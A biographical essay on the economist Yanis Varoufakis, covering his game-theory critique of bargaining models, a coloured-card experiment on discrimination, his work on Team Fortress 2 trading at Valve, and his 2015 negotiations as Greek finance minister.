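# Yanis Varoufakis: from game theory to the Greek finance ministry and the criticism of digital platforms

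## Economist and critic of economics, 1978 to 2011

Yanis Varoufakis, born in Athens in 1961, is a Greek and Australian economist, writer and politician. He was finance minister of Greece from January to July 2015, at the height of its dispute with its creditors, and he now argues that digital platforms have replaced capitalism with a system he calls "technofeudalism". For most of the three decades before he took office, he was a university economist who mainly studied the flaws of economics.

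### Training and posts

Greece lived under a military dictatorship from 1967 to 1974, and when Varoufakis was finishing school his parents feared another. Students would have been among its first targets, so he went to Britain in 1978. In *Beginnings*, a short memoir on his website, Varoufakis writes that he had wanted to study physics but chose economics, at the University of Essex, because he had decided that it was the common language of politics. The lectures struck him as simplistic models built on "third rate" mathematics, and after a few weeks he moved to the mathematics school to study the subject properly, though his 1981 degree is in mathematical economics. He took a master's in mathematical statistics at Birmingham in 1982.

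Varoufakis returned to economics through the study of strikes. While looking for a thesis topic, he came across a statistical test of a model of industrial disputes, and its sloppiness annoyed him so much that he set out to refute it. His Essex doctorate, *Optimisation and Strikes* (1987), compared rival statistical and game-theoretical models of strikes on American and British data. In *Unity is Strength*, he complains that such models assumed at least one side of the negotiation was irrational, and implies that it was the workers' side.

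By then he was already teaching. He was an assistant at Essex from October 1983, moved to the University of East Anglia in April 1985, and also taught at Cambridge for part of his time there. His own records of the Cambridge post differ. His 2014 *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as "Fellow and University Lecturer" from April 1986, while the 2018 version gives the more modest title of "Teaching Fellow - Lector" and a start date of April 1987.

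In *Early academic path*, Varoufakis dates his break with Britain to the night of Margaret Thatcher's third election victory in 1987. He told the journalist Gina Poulos (2019) that constant cuts had made the universities miserable. Returning to Greece meant conscription, and he could not teach in French or German. Then the University of Sydney sent a telegram offering him a lectureship he had not applied for. He declined, but received a second telegram telling him not to be silly and to try it for six months. He arrived in 1988 and stayed until 2000, apart from a year at Glasgow in 1995–96. Sydney then had two economics degrees, a mainstream one and a rival run by rebels against it, and by his account he was the only lecturer who taught on both.

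He left Australia out of nostalgia and dislike of John Howard's conservative government. The University of Athens appointed him associate professor in 2000 and full professor in 2006. He also did three months of military service, which he had been avoiding, and set up a doctoral programme that did not survive the crisis after 2010.

### The case against game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central tool is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. He also proposed a solution to bargaining. Suppose two people can share a prize if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. Nash argued that rational bargainers choose the split that maximises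 the product of their utilities, u₁(x) · u₂(1 − x), where x is the first person's share. If Jill values money in proportion to its amount (u₁ = x) and Jack is more afraid of losing the deal (u₂ = √(1 − x)), the product peaks at x = 2/3, so Jack gets a third of the prize instead of the half he would get if he valued money as Jill does.

Some theorists hoped to build all of social science on results like these. In *Game Theory*, Varoufakis (2008) quotes Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart, who called the subject a sort of "unified field" theory for the rational side of social science. He argued against that claim for about twenty years. In *A brief history of Rational Conflict*, he recalls that he shelved his thesis within months, partly because he had lost faith in econometrics and partly because he had become absorbed in a puzzle about conflict. He worked out the puzzle in *Rational Conflict* (1991),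 which he admits few people had both the interest and the technical skill to follow.

In *Being Greek and an Economist while Greece is Burning!*, a lecture to scholars of modern Greece, Varoufakis (2014) puts the argument much more simply. If economists had a correct theory of bargaining, T, it would have to predict both the terms of the final agreement and how long it would take to reach. But bargainers could learn T too, and would pay to do so. A union and a firm that both knew T would know what they would eventually agree to, so neither would have any reason to lose wages or sales before agreeing. Rational people who knew T would therefore settle immediately and never strike.

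He then argues that a negotiator whose opponent relies on T may gain by departing from it, because the departure confuses the opponent. If departing can be rational, T is not the sole rational guide to bargaining that it was supposed to be.

Most economists would answer the first step by pointing to private information, since the firm knows its profits and the union does not. A profitable firm loses more from each day of stoppage than a struggling one, so a firm that sits out a strike gives the union some evidence that it cannot pay. Both sides can know the theory and still need the strike, because the union cannot work out the firm's profits from the theory alone.

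The known weakness of this reply is that if the two sides can exchange offers very quickly, the information should come out quickly too, which makes long strikes hard to explain. Oliver Hart (1989), in *Bargaining and Strikes*, accepted this but showed that even a small delay between offers can produce substantial strikes if the firm's profitability starts to fall after the strike has gone on for a while. Varoufakis (1996), in *Bargaining and strikes*, objected that an explanation is "thin" if it needs an outside obstacle to quick settlement, and that without the obstacle only irrationality is left. Hart seems to have the stronger argument, because union leaders have to consult their members and managers their boards, so a gap of some days between offers is realistic in wage talks.

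*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) presented a more awkward result for theory T. In its model both sides are rational and fully informed, yet some equilibria include several periods of strikes before the agreement. Each side expects to do worse by departing from the equilibrium on its own, so foreseeing the agreement does not bring it forward. This invalidates the inference that two sides who both know the outcome will settle at once. It does less damage to the claim about uniqueness, since the model has multiple equilibria and rationality alone does not determine which one occurs.

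Varoufakis's alternative in the 1996 article starts from that last difficulty. Bargainers cannot deduce what to expect of each other, so they look at the record of past negotiations. Each side checks how often, in negotiations that got this far, the other side accepted an offer like the one it is considering. Extending a theorem of Peyton Young's, Varoufakis argues that if at least one side samples no more than half of the record, the two sides will very probably settle, after finitely many negotiations, on a convention in which they agree on the same split at the same stage every time. Strikes then stop, though nobody can work out in advance which split will become the convention.

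Strikes start again when somebody tests the convention. Suppose it gives construction workers 60% of the surplus they bargain over and miners 20%. A single mining union that refuses its 20% will probably get only a long strike. If enough other badly placed unions are also ready to fight, employers may begin to doubt that the old terms still hold. On this view, a strike helps to create the way the two sides bargain, whereas the private-information models treat it as revealing something that already existed.

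He also adds union politics to the model. Let z be the extra share that the leaders would demand. In his example, workers prefer their leaders to break the convention once they believe the chance of a break is above 1/(1 + z), which is about 83% for z = 0.2. Leaders who want a strike therefore need only persuade the workers to expect one. The model is ingenious but sketchy. He does not fit it to any strike data, and he says that the payoffs in the union example are arbitrary.

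For the claim that departing from the theory can pay, his best illustration is a game with seven gold coins. Ann may take one or two. If she takes two, the game ends; if she takes one, Bill gets the same choice, and so on. Game theorists solve this backwards. With two coins left, whoever is at the table takes both. With three left, the player before sees that coming and takes two, and the reasoning runs back to the start, where Ann takes two and the other five go to waste. (The article miscounts the rounds, but the conclusion stands.)

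Now suppose Ann takes one coin, which Bill had been certain she wouldn't do. She may be the kind of person who always takes one, in which case he should take one too and wait for a better moment to take two. But then a perfectly rational Ann has a reason to take one, so that she looks like that kind of person. This bluff cannot always work, because Bill would see through it, but it cannot always fail either. If it did, no rational Ann would try it, so Bill would take a single coin as a sign that she really was foolish, and the bluff would work. Varoufakis (1993) had already built an article, *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory*, around a game of this family, the "centipede game".

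Game theorists can handle a bluff that works some of the time. They assume a small, known chance that Ann is a compulsive one-coin taker, then look for an equilibrium in which a rational Ann imitates her with a certain probability. John Harsanyi supplied the general method, which treats an unknown opponent as a random draw from a known population of types. In the 2008 article, Varoufakis objects to the assumption that the odds are known. He argues that a good bluffer leaves you ignorant of the odds as well as of the type, and he sees no way to derive a solution without assuming that ignorance away.

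This seems right as a criticism of the claim that reason picks out one solution for every game, but many game theorists never needed that claim. They use equilibrium to rule out some outcomes and accept that several may remain. Varoufakis finds this unsatisfying, because a theory that can rationalise almost anything explains very little, but his own account of strikes is itself evolutionary game theory. He also taught game theory for years and wrote a textbook on it with Shaun Hargreaves-Heap, an economist at the University of East Anglia, published in 1995 and heavily revised in 2004.

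### Red cards and blue cards

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, tested whether people really do fall into arbitrary conventions. They used 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, in 32 sessions of 16 to 26 players. Everyone played 32 rounds of each of two games and never met the same opponent twice in a row. One game was Hawk–Dove, a simple model of hard and soft bargaining. The other added a third option, which amounts to co-operation, although the players saw only numbered strategies. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first, and the four cells at the top left are the Hawk–Dove game.

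| | Hawk | Dove | Co-operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2, −2 | 2, 0 | 4, −1 |
| **Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Co-operate** | −1, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a fraction p of a population plays hawk in the smaller game, a hawk earns 2 − 4p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/3, where an unlabelled population should settle. But if players can see that some are red and some blue, it becomes stable for red to play hawk against blue, or for blue to play hawk against red. In the larger game, two co-operators do better than any equilibrium allows, but each could gain by switching to hawk, so standard theory predicts that co-operation will die out.

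In 24 of the sessions each player drew a red or a blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone, and the computer then showed each opponent's colour. In 16 of these the players began with plain Hawk–Dove. A pecking order by colour formed in 15 of the 16, on average about halfway through the first game. Blue dominated in nine sessions and red in six, as one would expect if early accident alone decided the order. In the other eight sessions with colours the players began with the larger game, and a pecking order formed in that game only once. The mere presence of the co-operative option seems to have hindered it.

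Players behaved surprisingly towards others of their own colour. In the last eleven rounds of the larger game, in sessions with a pecking order, two players of the disadvantaged colour co-operated with each other in 89.9% of their meetings. Two players of the advantaged colour did so in only 4%, and in half of their meetings both played hawk. In coloured sessions without a pecking order, the rate of mutual co-operation was 8.2%. Co-operation helped the disadvantaged players considerably, and over the whole of the larger game they averaged 70.5 cents a round, against 77 for the advantaged colour. Their co-operation also varied with what they expected from each other. A disadvantaged player who expected co-operation from one of their own colour returned it in 830 cases out of 841, while one who did not expect it co-operated in 29 out of 67.

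Standard theory does not explain this well. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that players of the two colours learned different ideas of what they were entitled to from the first game, so the losers saw an equal split as fair while the winners saw it as a loss. They call this "at best, suggestive", and mention that the losers may simply have come to see themselves as a group. Many of their significance tests treat repeated choices by the same people as independent, a problem they acknowledge in a footnote. The count of sessions, 15 of 16 against 1 of 8, does not depend on that assumption.

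### The crisis that made him known

By his own account, Varoufakis had published nothing on the Greek economy before 2010, but from 2004 he advised George Papandreou, who led the centre-left party PASOK in opposition. He thought Papandreou was the one politician immune to the growing hostility towards immigrants. He thought much less of Papandreou's economic team, and resigned. He dates his resignation to 2006, but Pilkington (2012) writes in *The New Priesthood* that he advised Papandreou until 2007.

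Papandreou became prime minister in October 2009, and his government announced that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Lenders demanded ever higher interest, and by the spring of 2010 Greece could not refinance its debts. As a euro member, it could not devalue its currency or print its own money. In May 2010 the other eurozone states and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €110 billion. A second bailout of €130 billion followed in 2012, along with a write-down of the debt held by private bondholders. The main condition of the loans was austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax rises to reduce the deficit. The European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF, together known as the troika, supervised it. By 2013 the economy had shrunk by about a quarter, and more than a quarter of the workforce was unemployed.

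Varoufakis opposed the loans before Greece took them. In February 2010 he called on the government to declare the state bankrupt, default while staying in the euro, and negotiate with its creditors before asking anyone for money. A loan helps a borrower who is short of cash, but he argued that Greece was insolvent and that a new loan would add to the debt it could not repay, while austerity shrank the income it needed for repayment. If income falls by a quarter, the ratio of debt to income rises by a third even with no new borrowing. In his lecture to the scholars of modern Greece, he said the real beneficiaries of the loans were French and German banks, whose losses passed to Europe's taxpayers.

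The main argument against him was that a default that shut off lending would have forced deeper cuts at once, because in 2010 the Greek state was spending much more than it collected even before it paid any interest. Other governments also feared for their own banks. Later events supported his view of the debt. Private creditors took losses in 2012, and in 2013 the IMF conceded that an earlier restructuring would have been better for Greece.

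*A Modest Proposal* (2010), which he wrote with Stuart Holland, a former British Labour MP, set out his plan for the whole eurozone. Its main claim is that Europe could deal with its debts, its banks and its lack of investment under the existing treaties, without making German taxpayers pay or guarantee anyone's debts. The ECB would issue its own bonds to refinance each state's debt up to the treaty limit of 60% of national income, and the state would repay that debt at the ECB's low interest rate. Europe's rescue fund would put capital directly into weak banks, so that bank losses no longer ruined governments' finances. The European Investment Bank would pay for a large investment programme.

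The debt scheme would help some states more than others. A country that owed 120% of its income could move half of its debt to the lower interest rate. Greece, which owed nearly 150%, could move about two-fifths, and would still have had to default on much of the rest or find some way to carry it. It is also unclear who would bear the loss if a state stopped paying the ECB. Holland and Varoufakis saw the bank as only a go-between, but that is hard to reconcile with its name being on the bonds. An official in Brussels who liked Varoufakis's proposal for the euro advised him that someone without a Greek accent should present it to the Germans.

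*The Global Minotaur* (2011) made a wider argument that he had first published in 2003 with Joseph Halevi, a colleague from Sydney. The Minotaur is the American trade deficit. From the 1970s, he argues, the United States bought the surplus goods of Germany, Japan and later China, and the foreign owners sent their profits back to Wall Street, as Athens in the myth sent its young to Crete to be eaten. This kept the world's factories busy and gave bankers billions of dollars a day, on which they built vast amounts of private debt. When that debt collapsed in 2008, so did the arrangement that had kept up world demand. The eurozone suffered worst because it relied on American demand and had no mechanism for moving surpluses from Germany to places like Greece.

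Varoufakis later recounted that at a panel on the Greek budget in November 2006, he ignored the budget and warned the audience that the American property bubble was certain to burst and would bring down global finance. The chairman said he could not see where such glum predictions came from.

But a good forecast of the crash does not prove an explanation of its cause. A country's external deficit equals, by definition, the capital that flows into it, so the accounts cannot show whether American spending or foreign saving caused the inflow. Ben Bernanke, later head of the US Federal Reserve, looked at much the same flows in 2005 and attributed them to a glut of saving abroad.

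During the crisis, Varoufakis appeared on the BBC and CNN with the caption "Greek economist", which he found uncomfortable because he had spent his career arguing that nobody should treat economists as experts. He also wrote about the crisis on a blog, whose readers included Gabe Newell, the head of the video-game company Valve.

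## Valve, Texas and the study of digital markets, 2011 to 2014

In October 2011 Gabe Newell sent Varoufakis an email that began, "I'm the president of a videogame company." Valve was considering linking the economies of two of its games through a shared currency, and was struggling with the balance of payments between them, when Newell realized that "this is Germany and Greece". He wrote that he had been running an imaginary Varoufakis in his head and wanted to know if the real one was interested. Suderman's *A multiplayer game environment is actually a dream come true* gives the 2011 date. The Nation's *The Videogame That Yanis Varoufakis Used to Study the Eurozone* dates the email to October 2013, after Varoufakis had left Valve.

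Newell compared games that share a currency to countries in the euro. Suppose the players of one game produce items that everybody wants and the players of another do not. If each game had its own currency, the second game's currency could lose value until its items were cheap enough to sell. With a shared currency that cannot happen, and the players of the second game run out of money, much as Greece did.

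Valve, a company based near Seattle, was known for the games Half-Life and Portal. It also ran Steam, an online platform where people buy games and trade virtual goods. Much of that trade was in items from Team Fortress 2 (TF2), a team shooting game released in 2007. Valve made the game free in 2011 and from then on earned money from it by selling items. The most sought-after items were hats, which do not help a player win. In the dissertation *On Cooperation, Coordination, and Virtual Economies*, which draws on Valve's own records, Baumer (2016) counted more than 70 million trades on Steam between August 2011 and May 2013, an average of more than one a second.

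Varoufakis visited Valve during a speaking tour and became its first economist-in-residence, working there from early 2012 to the middle of 2013. Because he distrusted econometrics, he was attracted to an economy in which he could see every trade and needed no samples. He also hoped to change the rules and watch how people reacted, which no government would let him do. Even a complete record of trades could not show what players would have done under other rules. Only experiments could show that, and they proved awkward to run. He told Plumer (2012), in *The economics of video games*, that whenever he ran randomised trials of different prices, the players quickly worked out what Valve was doing and told each other on message boards.

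### Guns, hats and earmuffs

Varoufakis promised weekly reports on Valve's blog but published only four posts, between June and August 2012. The second, published on 22 June, contains most of what he has made public about his results. It is about arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices for the same goods. He explains it with an imaginary economy in which one laser gun trades for two hats or three earmuffs, so one hat should trade for 1.5 earmuffs.

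Suppose a hat fetches 3 earmuffs instead. A player with 6 earmuffs can buy 2 guns, swap the guns for 4 hats and sell the hats for 12 earmuffs. She has doubled her earmuffs without producing anything, and she can repeat the trades. Other players copy her, and as more of them offer earmuffs for guns, gun owners start asking for more. If hats stay at 3 earmuffs, the trades yield no profit once a gun fetches 6, because a player then ends up with as many earmuffs as she started with. Varoufakis calls this state equilibrium, meaning that all exchange rates are consistent and no arbitrage is left.

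A real game has too many exchange rates for anyone to check by eye. Each of N items can trade against N − 1 others, and the rate of hats for guns is the inverse of the rate of guns for hats, so there are N(N − 1)/2 rates. A hundred items have 4,950. Varoufakis put the number of items in TF2 at more than 35,000, which gives over 600 million rates. In equilibrium, nearly all of these are redundant. If all other goods are priced in one good, called the numéraire, people can calculate every other rate by division, so a hundred items need only 99 prices.

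One player replied that the game had far fewer than 35,000 tradable items. Baumer counted about 630 types of item at the start of the records and over 1,600 at the end, so Varoufakis may have counted every variant separately. But even 1,600 items have about 1.3 million exchange rates between pairs.

When the exchange rates between items disagree, a hat has several prices at once. Suppose players trade ten hats for three keys, which Valve sold for $2.49 each. A hat is then worth 0.3 of a key in direct trade, but only 0.25 if it is traded for guns and the guns for keys. Varoufakis combined such figures into a single price, giving more weight to more frequent kinds of trade. If players swapped hats for guns three times as often as for keys, a weighted average would be about 0.26. He called the unit a "notional key", a made-up currency that matches the real key only when arbitrage has disappeared.

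Varoufakis then calculated how far the exchange rates were from being consistent with one another, squared the gaps and added them up to produce an index of arbitrage for the period from 13 November 2011 to 23 May 2012. Zero would mean equilibrium. The economy never stayed in equilibrium for long. The index peaked around the Christmas sale and major releases of new items, which players needed time to price, and fell again as they learned. As one player noticed, Varoufakis gave no units for the index, so readers could tell when prices were most inconsistent but not how much anyone could have earned from arbitrage.

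Several players doubted that this was arbitrage. One argued that traders spend so much time finding partners and comparing offers that part of their gain is really a wage. Another, a finance student, pointed out that people who buy items just after a release risk being unable to resell them, and that many lose. Varoufakis, who seems to have written the reply to the first player, insisted that arbitrage simply means buying low and selling high, and that there would be no room for it if information were perfect and trade costless. This answers the objection to the word "arbitrage" but concedes the economic point, since a conventional economist has nothing to explain if prices differ because trading is costly and information is incomplete.

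### Barter or money

Varoufakis had expected one item to become money. Under barter, a player who has a hat and wants a gun must find someone who has a gun and wants that hat. As trade grows, people usually solve this problem by settling on one good that everybody accepts. But he reported that barter still prevailed in TF2 even though trade was growing very fast. He told Plumer that this made Valve's games a rare chance to test general equilibrium theory, which economists use to model a whole economy and which starts from barter.

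Players disagreed with him straight away. Several said they priced everything in refined metal, which they made from spare weapons, and that traders used a shared spreadsheet of prices. One described metal as pocket change, keys as dimes and "Bill's Hats" as dollars. Earbuds, a promotional item, ranked above these. Traders used them to buy the rarest hats, and they held their value at about $30. Another player counted at least six items in use as currency.

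Baumer and his co-authors later also identified six money goods: three grades of metal, keys, Bill's Hats and earbuds. They built a network showing which goods people exchanged for which, and looked for the shortest route from each good to every other, treating routes with heavier trade as shorter. By October 2011, a month before Varoufakis's index begins, almost all of these routes ran through the six money goods. Baumer concluded that the transition from barter to money was complete. This goes a little too far, because the method measures routes, not the amount of trade. The same records include over 9 million simple purchases with money goods, but also 8.5 million direct swaps of one ordinary item for another.

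So Varoufakis overlooked the money, though he was right that no single currency had taken over. Players mostly used metal for cheap items and keys for mid-priced ones, while earbuds and Bill's Hats mattered only for expensive ones. Baumer attributes this to the fact that nobody can split a key to buy something cheap, and nobody wants to count out hundreds of pieces of metal for a rare hat. The goods resemble coins and banknotes in this respect, but their exchange rates moved. A key cost a little over two refined metal in August 2011 and nearly six by May 2013.

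In *Digital Economies*, a lecture to investment professionals in Seattle, Varoufakis (2014) described "islands" of players, each with its own currency, and inferred from them that no currency naturally tends to dominate the world. The dollar's dominance would then need a political explanation, such as American power. That may be true, but TF2 is poor evidence for it, because players may have needed several currencies only because they could not divide their items, whereas dollars are divisible.

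### Advice to Valve

Some of the trade in hats had begun outside the game. Varoufakis (2022) recalls in *Discussing Crypto, the Left & Technofeudalism with Evgeny Morozov* that players would meet on eBay, agree on a price, sometimes thousands of dollars, and go back into the game, where the seller handed over the hat. A dishonest seller could have kept both the hat and the money. Valve built trading into the game partly so that players would need less trust in each other, and partly to take the profit that had been going to eBay.

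This was not his idea, since Baumer dates the first trading platform to September 2010. Valve did open a marketplace with posted prices at the end of 2012, while Varoufakis was working there, but it is unclear how much his advice contributed. He says in Aftermath's *Yanis Varoufakis Thinks Capitalism Has Been Killed By Technofeudalism* that a confidentiality agreement limits what he can say. He advised Valve on monetisation, particularly how far it could go in making money from the game before it spoiled the fun. He also studied whether the economy was stable, because he and Valve feared a bubble in item prices. If it burst, players could lose a lot of money and leave.

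Varoufakis defends the in-game stores by arguing that players would otherwise have traded outside Valve's platform, where the company had no control. Aftermath takes the later boom in gambling with items from Counter-Strike, another Valve game, as proof that he was right. But the boom seems to weaken his argument, because Valve had already brought trading onto its platform and a multi-billion-dollar gambling business still grew up outside it.

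The project Varoufakis most regrets losing was a set of prediction markets in which players would have competed to forecast inflation, growth and interest rates. A player might have earned points, for example, for predicting next month's inflation better than the Federal Reserve. He believes that Steam's users, whom he puts at 100 million, would have produced better forecasts than the IMF or Goldman Sachs. Valve never built the markets, so this was not tested. A large crowd forecasts well only if enough of its members know something about the subject and the mistakes of the rest roughly cancel out.

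Varoufakis says "commodification won" on Steam, and he now thinks that Valve helped bring about technofeudalism. In 2013 he was still wondering aloud about Newell's original question, whether Valve should fix the exchange rates between its games as the eurozone had done. According to The Nation, he left without answering it.

### Texas, Stockholm and Seattle

In January 2013 Varoufakis, who also held a post in Stockholm, joined the LBJ School of Public Affairs at the University of Texas at Austin. One of his colleagues there was the economist James Galbraith, who became the third author of the *Modest Proposal* in its 2013 version. Varoufakis thought that public policy students could learn a lot from video games. As he recounts in *Gabe Newell on 'Productivity, Economics, Political Institutions and the Future of Corporations'* (2013), he suggested that the school invite Newell, who spoke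 there on 30 January.

Varoufakis gave the Seattle lecture in May 2014, and called himself a "sceptical enthusiast" about digital economies. He told the investment professionals that his index had shown the efficient-market hypothesis to be "plainly false". Economists usually take the hypothesis to mean that prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can expect to make systematic profits beyond a fair return for costs and risks. He argued that all the traders in TF2 are real people who can see every offer and every trade at the same moment, so if arbitrage persists there, it persists despite perfect information.

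But the players did not have perfect information. Baumer notes that TF2 had no bid and ask prices in this period, and players had to find trading partners one at a time. Varoufakis had asked in 2012 whether Valve should let players see his index. The traders were also not all people acting for themselves, since a group of 88 automated accounts, apparently under one owner, started over 17.5% of all TF2 trades.

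Trading was also expensive. Baumer estimates that a player who sold a typical item in 2012 and immediately bought it back would have lost 25 to 35% of its value. He infers this from how widely prices varied, so using it to explain why they varied would be circular. Profits are better evidence. The 88 accounts traded around the clock for a gross margin of about 2%, and Baumer found nobody who made large profits from speculation. This looks more like payment for a service than easy profit. Prices also varied less as the market matured.

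Varoufakis was much more careful in his claims about whole economies. Three months earlier he had told Suderman that economists might one day use games to run controlled experiments on recessions, once the games had proper markets for labour and credit. In Seattle he stressed that games did not yet have these markets, and that what he had learned from games therefore had no macroeconomic content.

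Varoufakis compared Valve's game Team Fortress 2 with a prisoner-of-war camp that the economist Robert Radford described in 1945. Goods arrived in the camp in Red Cross parcels, much as Valve drops hats into its game. The prisoners traded the goods, and cigarettes became money. When bombs fell nearby, the prisoners smoked more, which left fewer cigarettes to spend, and prices fell. Some prisoners worked as barbers or valets, but none hired others for a wage to make goods he could sell at a profit. A market for lending cigarettes started but collapsed because too many borrowers defaulted.

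The comparison suits TF2 better than it suits games in general. Plumer describes how players in Second Life put money into virtual banks that lent it to land developers and casinos. When these banks failed in 2007, customers of one lost $750,000 in real money. EVE Online also had banks, and one collapsed after its founder took the deposits. Varoufakis had found nothing like this in the games he studied, but his claim in the lecture was broader.

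Varoufakis said that debt is to capitalism what Hell is to Christianity: unpleasant but necessary. He thought it distinguished capitalism from feudalism. Under feudalism, peasants produced the crop and the lord took his share, then sold some of it and lent out the money. A capitalist starts with a loan, uses it to pay wages and rent in advance, and keeps whatever is left after selling the product.

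Varoufakis admired Bitcoin as an algorithm but rejected it as money, mainly because its limited supply could cause deflation. The supply grows more and more slowly and will eventually stop growing. He said this would happen in a few years, but the last coins are not due until about 2140. If people priced everything in Bitcoin and the economy grew faster than the supply of coins, prices would tend to fall while debts stayed the same. A worker whose wage fell by 20% would have to work 125 hours to repay a debt that used to take 100. So many debtors would go bankrupt that a depression would follow, as happened under the gold standard.

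One answer is that banks could lend more than the coins they hold, as they did under the gold standard. In the 2022 interview Varoufakis accepts that they would, but he expects a boom and then a worse crash. In 2014 he doubted that Bitcoin would grow much, but by 2021 it was worth more than a trillion dollars. People mostly hold it as an investment, however, and few set wages or take out loans in it, so his argument about money remains untested.

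Varoufakis did see a use for the technology behind Bitcoin. Eurozone governments could sell digital coins for euros and later accept them as payment for a larger amount of tax. This would give governments a source of money outside the banks and bond markets, and a public ledger would show how many coins they had issued. But the scheme is still a form of borrowing, since the state would collect less tax later.

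Varoufakis ended the lecture by discussing corporations. He regarded firms as islands without markets because managers allocate work inside them by command rather than by price. Valve was an odd example because, as he had written in *Why Valve?* (2012), it had no bosses. Its customers were also unusual because they designed items and sold them through Valve's store, and the company's own designers could not compete with them.

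Varoufakis said that a games company at first grows stronger when its customers create things, because it takes a share of what they create. Later the players get tools to build whole games, and the company's designers realise that they can leave and work with the players directly. Neither group needs the corporation any longer, since another copy of a digital product costs almost nothing. He said 3D printers might make even carmakers unnecessary in the same way. He thought the internet could revive democracy only if corporations lost their power in some such way, because voters had little control over the economy.

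Varoufakis underestimated the power of Valve's platform, Steam. Designers can leave the company, but they still need to reach players, who stay on Steam because their friends, games and virtual items are there. A developer who sets up alone and sells through Steam gives Valve about 30% of the price.

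## Finance minister and party founder, 2015 to 2026

Varoufakis was still teaching in Texas when Alexis Tsipras, the leader of the left-wing party Syriza, offered him the finance ministry in November 2014. Two months earlier, Tsipras had announced an economic programme of wage rises, benefits and investment, and Varoufakis had written an attack on it within half an hour of reading it. He wished that Tsipras had promised "blood, sweat and tears" instead. The conservative prime minister, Antonis Samaras, quoted the attack in parliament to criticise Syriza.

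### What he asked of the creditors

Varoufakis describes what followed in his memoir of the crisis, *Adults in the Room* (2017). Before accepting the post, he got Tsipras and two close colleagues to agree to six aims, which are quoted in Toussaint's *Yanis Varoufakis's Account of the Greek Crisis* (2018). The first was debt restructuring. The primary surplus, what a government has left over before it pays interest, should be no more than 1.5% of national income, with no new austerity. The existing bailout programme required 4.5%, a difference worth over €5 billion a year. The other aims were lower sales and business taxes, privatisation only where it protected workers and brought investment, a public development bank, and the transfer of Greece's bankrupt banks to the European Union.

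He proposed to restructure the debt by swapping it for new bonds. The ECB would exchange its Greek bonds for bonds of the same face value that paid a little interest but never fell due. Europe's bailout fund would exchange its loans for thirty-year bonds. Greece would pay nothing on these until its income recovered past a certain threshold, and the interest rate would then depend on its growth.

The growth link matters because a country's debt ratio depends partly on the gap between its interest rate and its growth rate. If debt and the primary surplus are shares d and s of national income, the interest rate is r and growth is g, next year's debt ratio is d(1 + r)/(1 + g) − s. Greece owed roughly 175% of its income. At a fixed interest rate of 2%, a year without growth or a surplus would raise that to 178.5%. If the interest rate instead equalled the growth rate, the ratio would stay at 175%,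 and any surplus would reduce it. Creditors would also earn more when Greece grew, so they would have a reason not to demand cuts that shrank its economy.

Varoufakis stressed that the plan contained no "haircut", or cut in the face value of the debt. But a bond with a face value of €100 that pays €1 a year forever is worth only €25 to an investor who wants a 4% return. In "On the Legacy of Greece's Oxi Referendum" (*Jacobin*, 2025), Varoufakis admits that such swaps, which he offered to spare the troika embarrassment, disguise a write-off.

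Éric Toussaint, a Belgian campaigner against government debt who helped lead a Greek parliamentary audit in 2015, thinks these aims were too moderate to succeed. The swaps needed the creditors' consent, and he argues that only suspending payments and auditing which debts were legitimate could have forced them to accept a real reduction. He also objects that any primary surplus ruled out a proper stimulus, and that Varoufakis agreed the new line with a handful of leaders without debate in Syriza.

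In the memoir, Varoufakis defends the moderation as deliberate. He says no official criticised the logic of the swaps, and that the head of a large American investment bank told him a Wall Street bankruptcy lawyer could have drafted them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the creditors could find the logic sound and still refuse. But Toussaint's alternative would have faced the same creditors, who could have let the banks fail much sooner. In 2018 the eurozone postponed interest and repayments on a large part of its loans, so disguised relief was politically possible, at least for a government that had accepted the eurozone's terms.

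### From the election to the resignation

Syriza won 36% of the vote and 149 of the 300 seats on 25 January 2015, and formed a coalition with the Independent Greeks, a small right-wing party. Varoufakis became finance minister on 27 January. On 4 February the ECB announced that it would stop accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for its ordinary loans to banks. The bonds' credit rating was below the ECB's minimum, which it had waived only while it expected Greece to complete the bailout programme. Greek banks could still get emergency loans from Greece's central bank, but these cost more and the ECB set the limit. If depositors kept withdrawing money and the ECB refused to raise the limit, the banks would have to close.

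Varoufakis told the Eurogroup, the eurozone's finance ministers, that his government recognised its predecessors' obligations but also had a mandate to renegotiate them, and he called for a compromise. By his account, the German minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, replied that elections could not be allowed to change economic policy. On 20 February the ministers extended the loan agreement by four months. The creditors would release no more money until they approved Greece's reforms, and Greece had to keep repaying old loans in the meantime.

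In the 2025 interview Varoufakis blames the failure of the talks on other governments' fear. Ireland, Portugal and Spain had imposed austerity on their own voters, and if Greece won better terms, those voters would ask why their governments hadn't fought too. France and Italy feared that they might need a bailout themselves. This is plausible, though it also lets him avoid asking whether he negotiated badly. In Mediapart's *We underestimated their power*, another witness from the Greek side, a government adviser, said that the Eurogroup's president, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, had threatened to sink the Greek banks, and that Schäuble had asked Varoufakis how much money he wanted in exchange for leaving the euro.

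Varoufakis could also threaten the ECB, which held Greek bonds bought earlier in the crisis. By signing an order, he could delay repayment or write off part of them. He believed this would have stopped the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, from buying Italian debt, because European law forbids the bank to finance governments and a loss on Greek bonds would have helped its opponents in the German courts. He says he told Draghi he would sign if the ECB shut the Greek banks. But he also says Tsipras kept putting off the decision, and that Tsipras's office told Draghi's staff in the spring not to worry. Nobody can know whether the threat would have worked. The ECB might have treated a default on the Greek bonds it held as grounds for cutting off the Greek banks at once.

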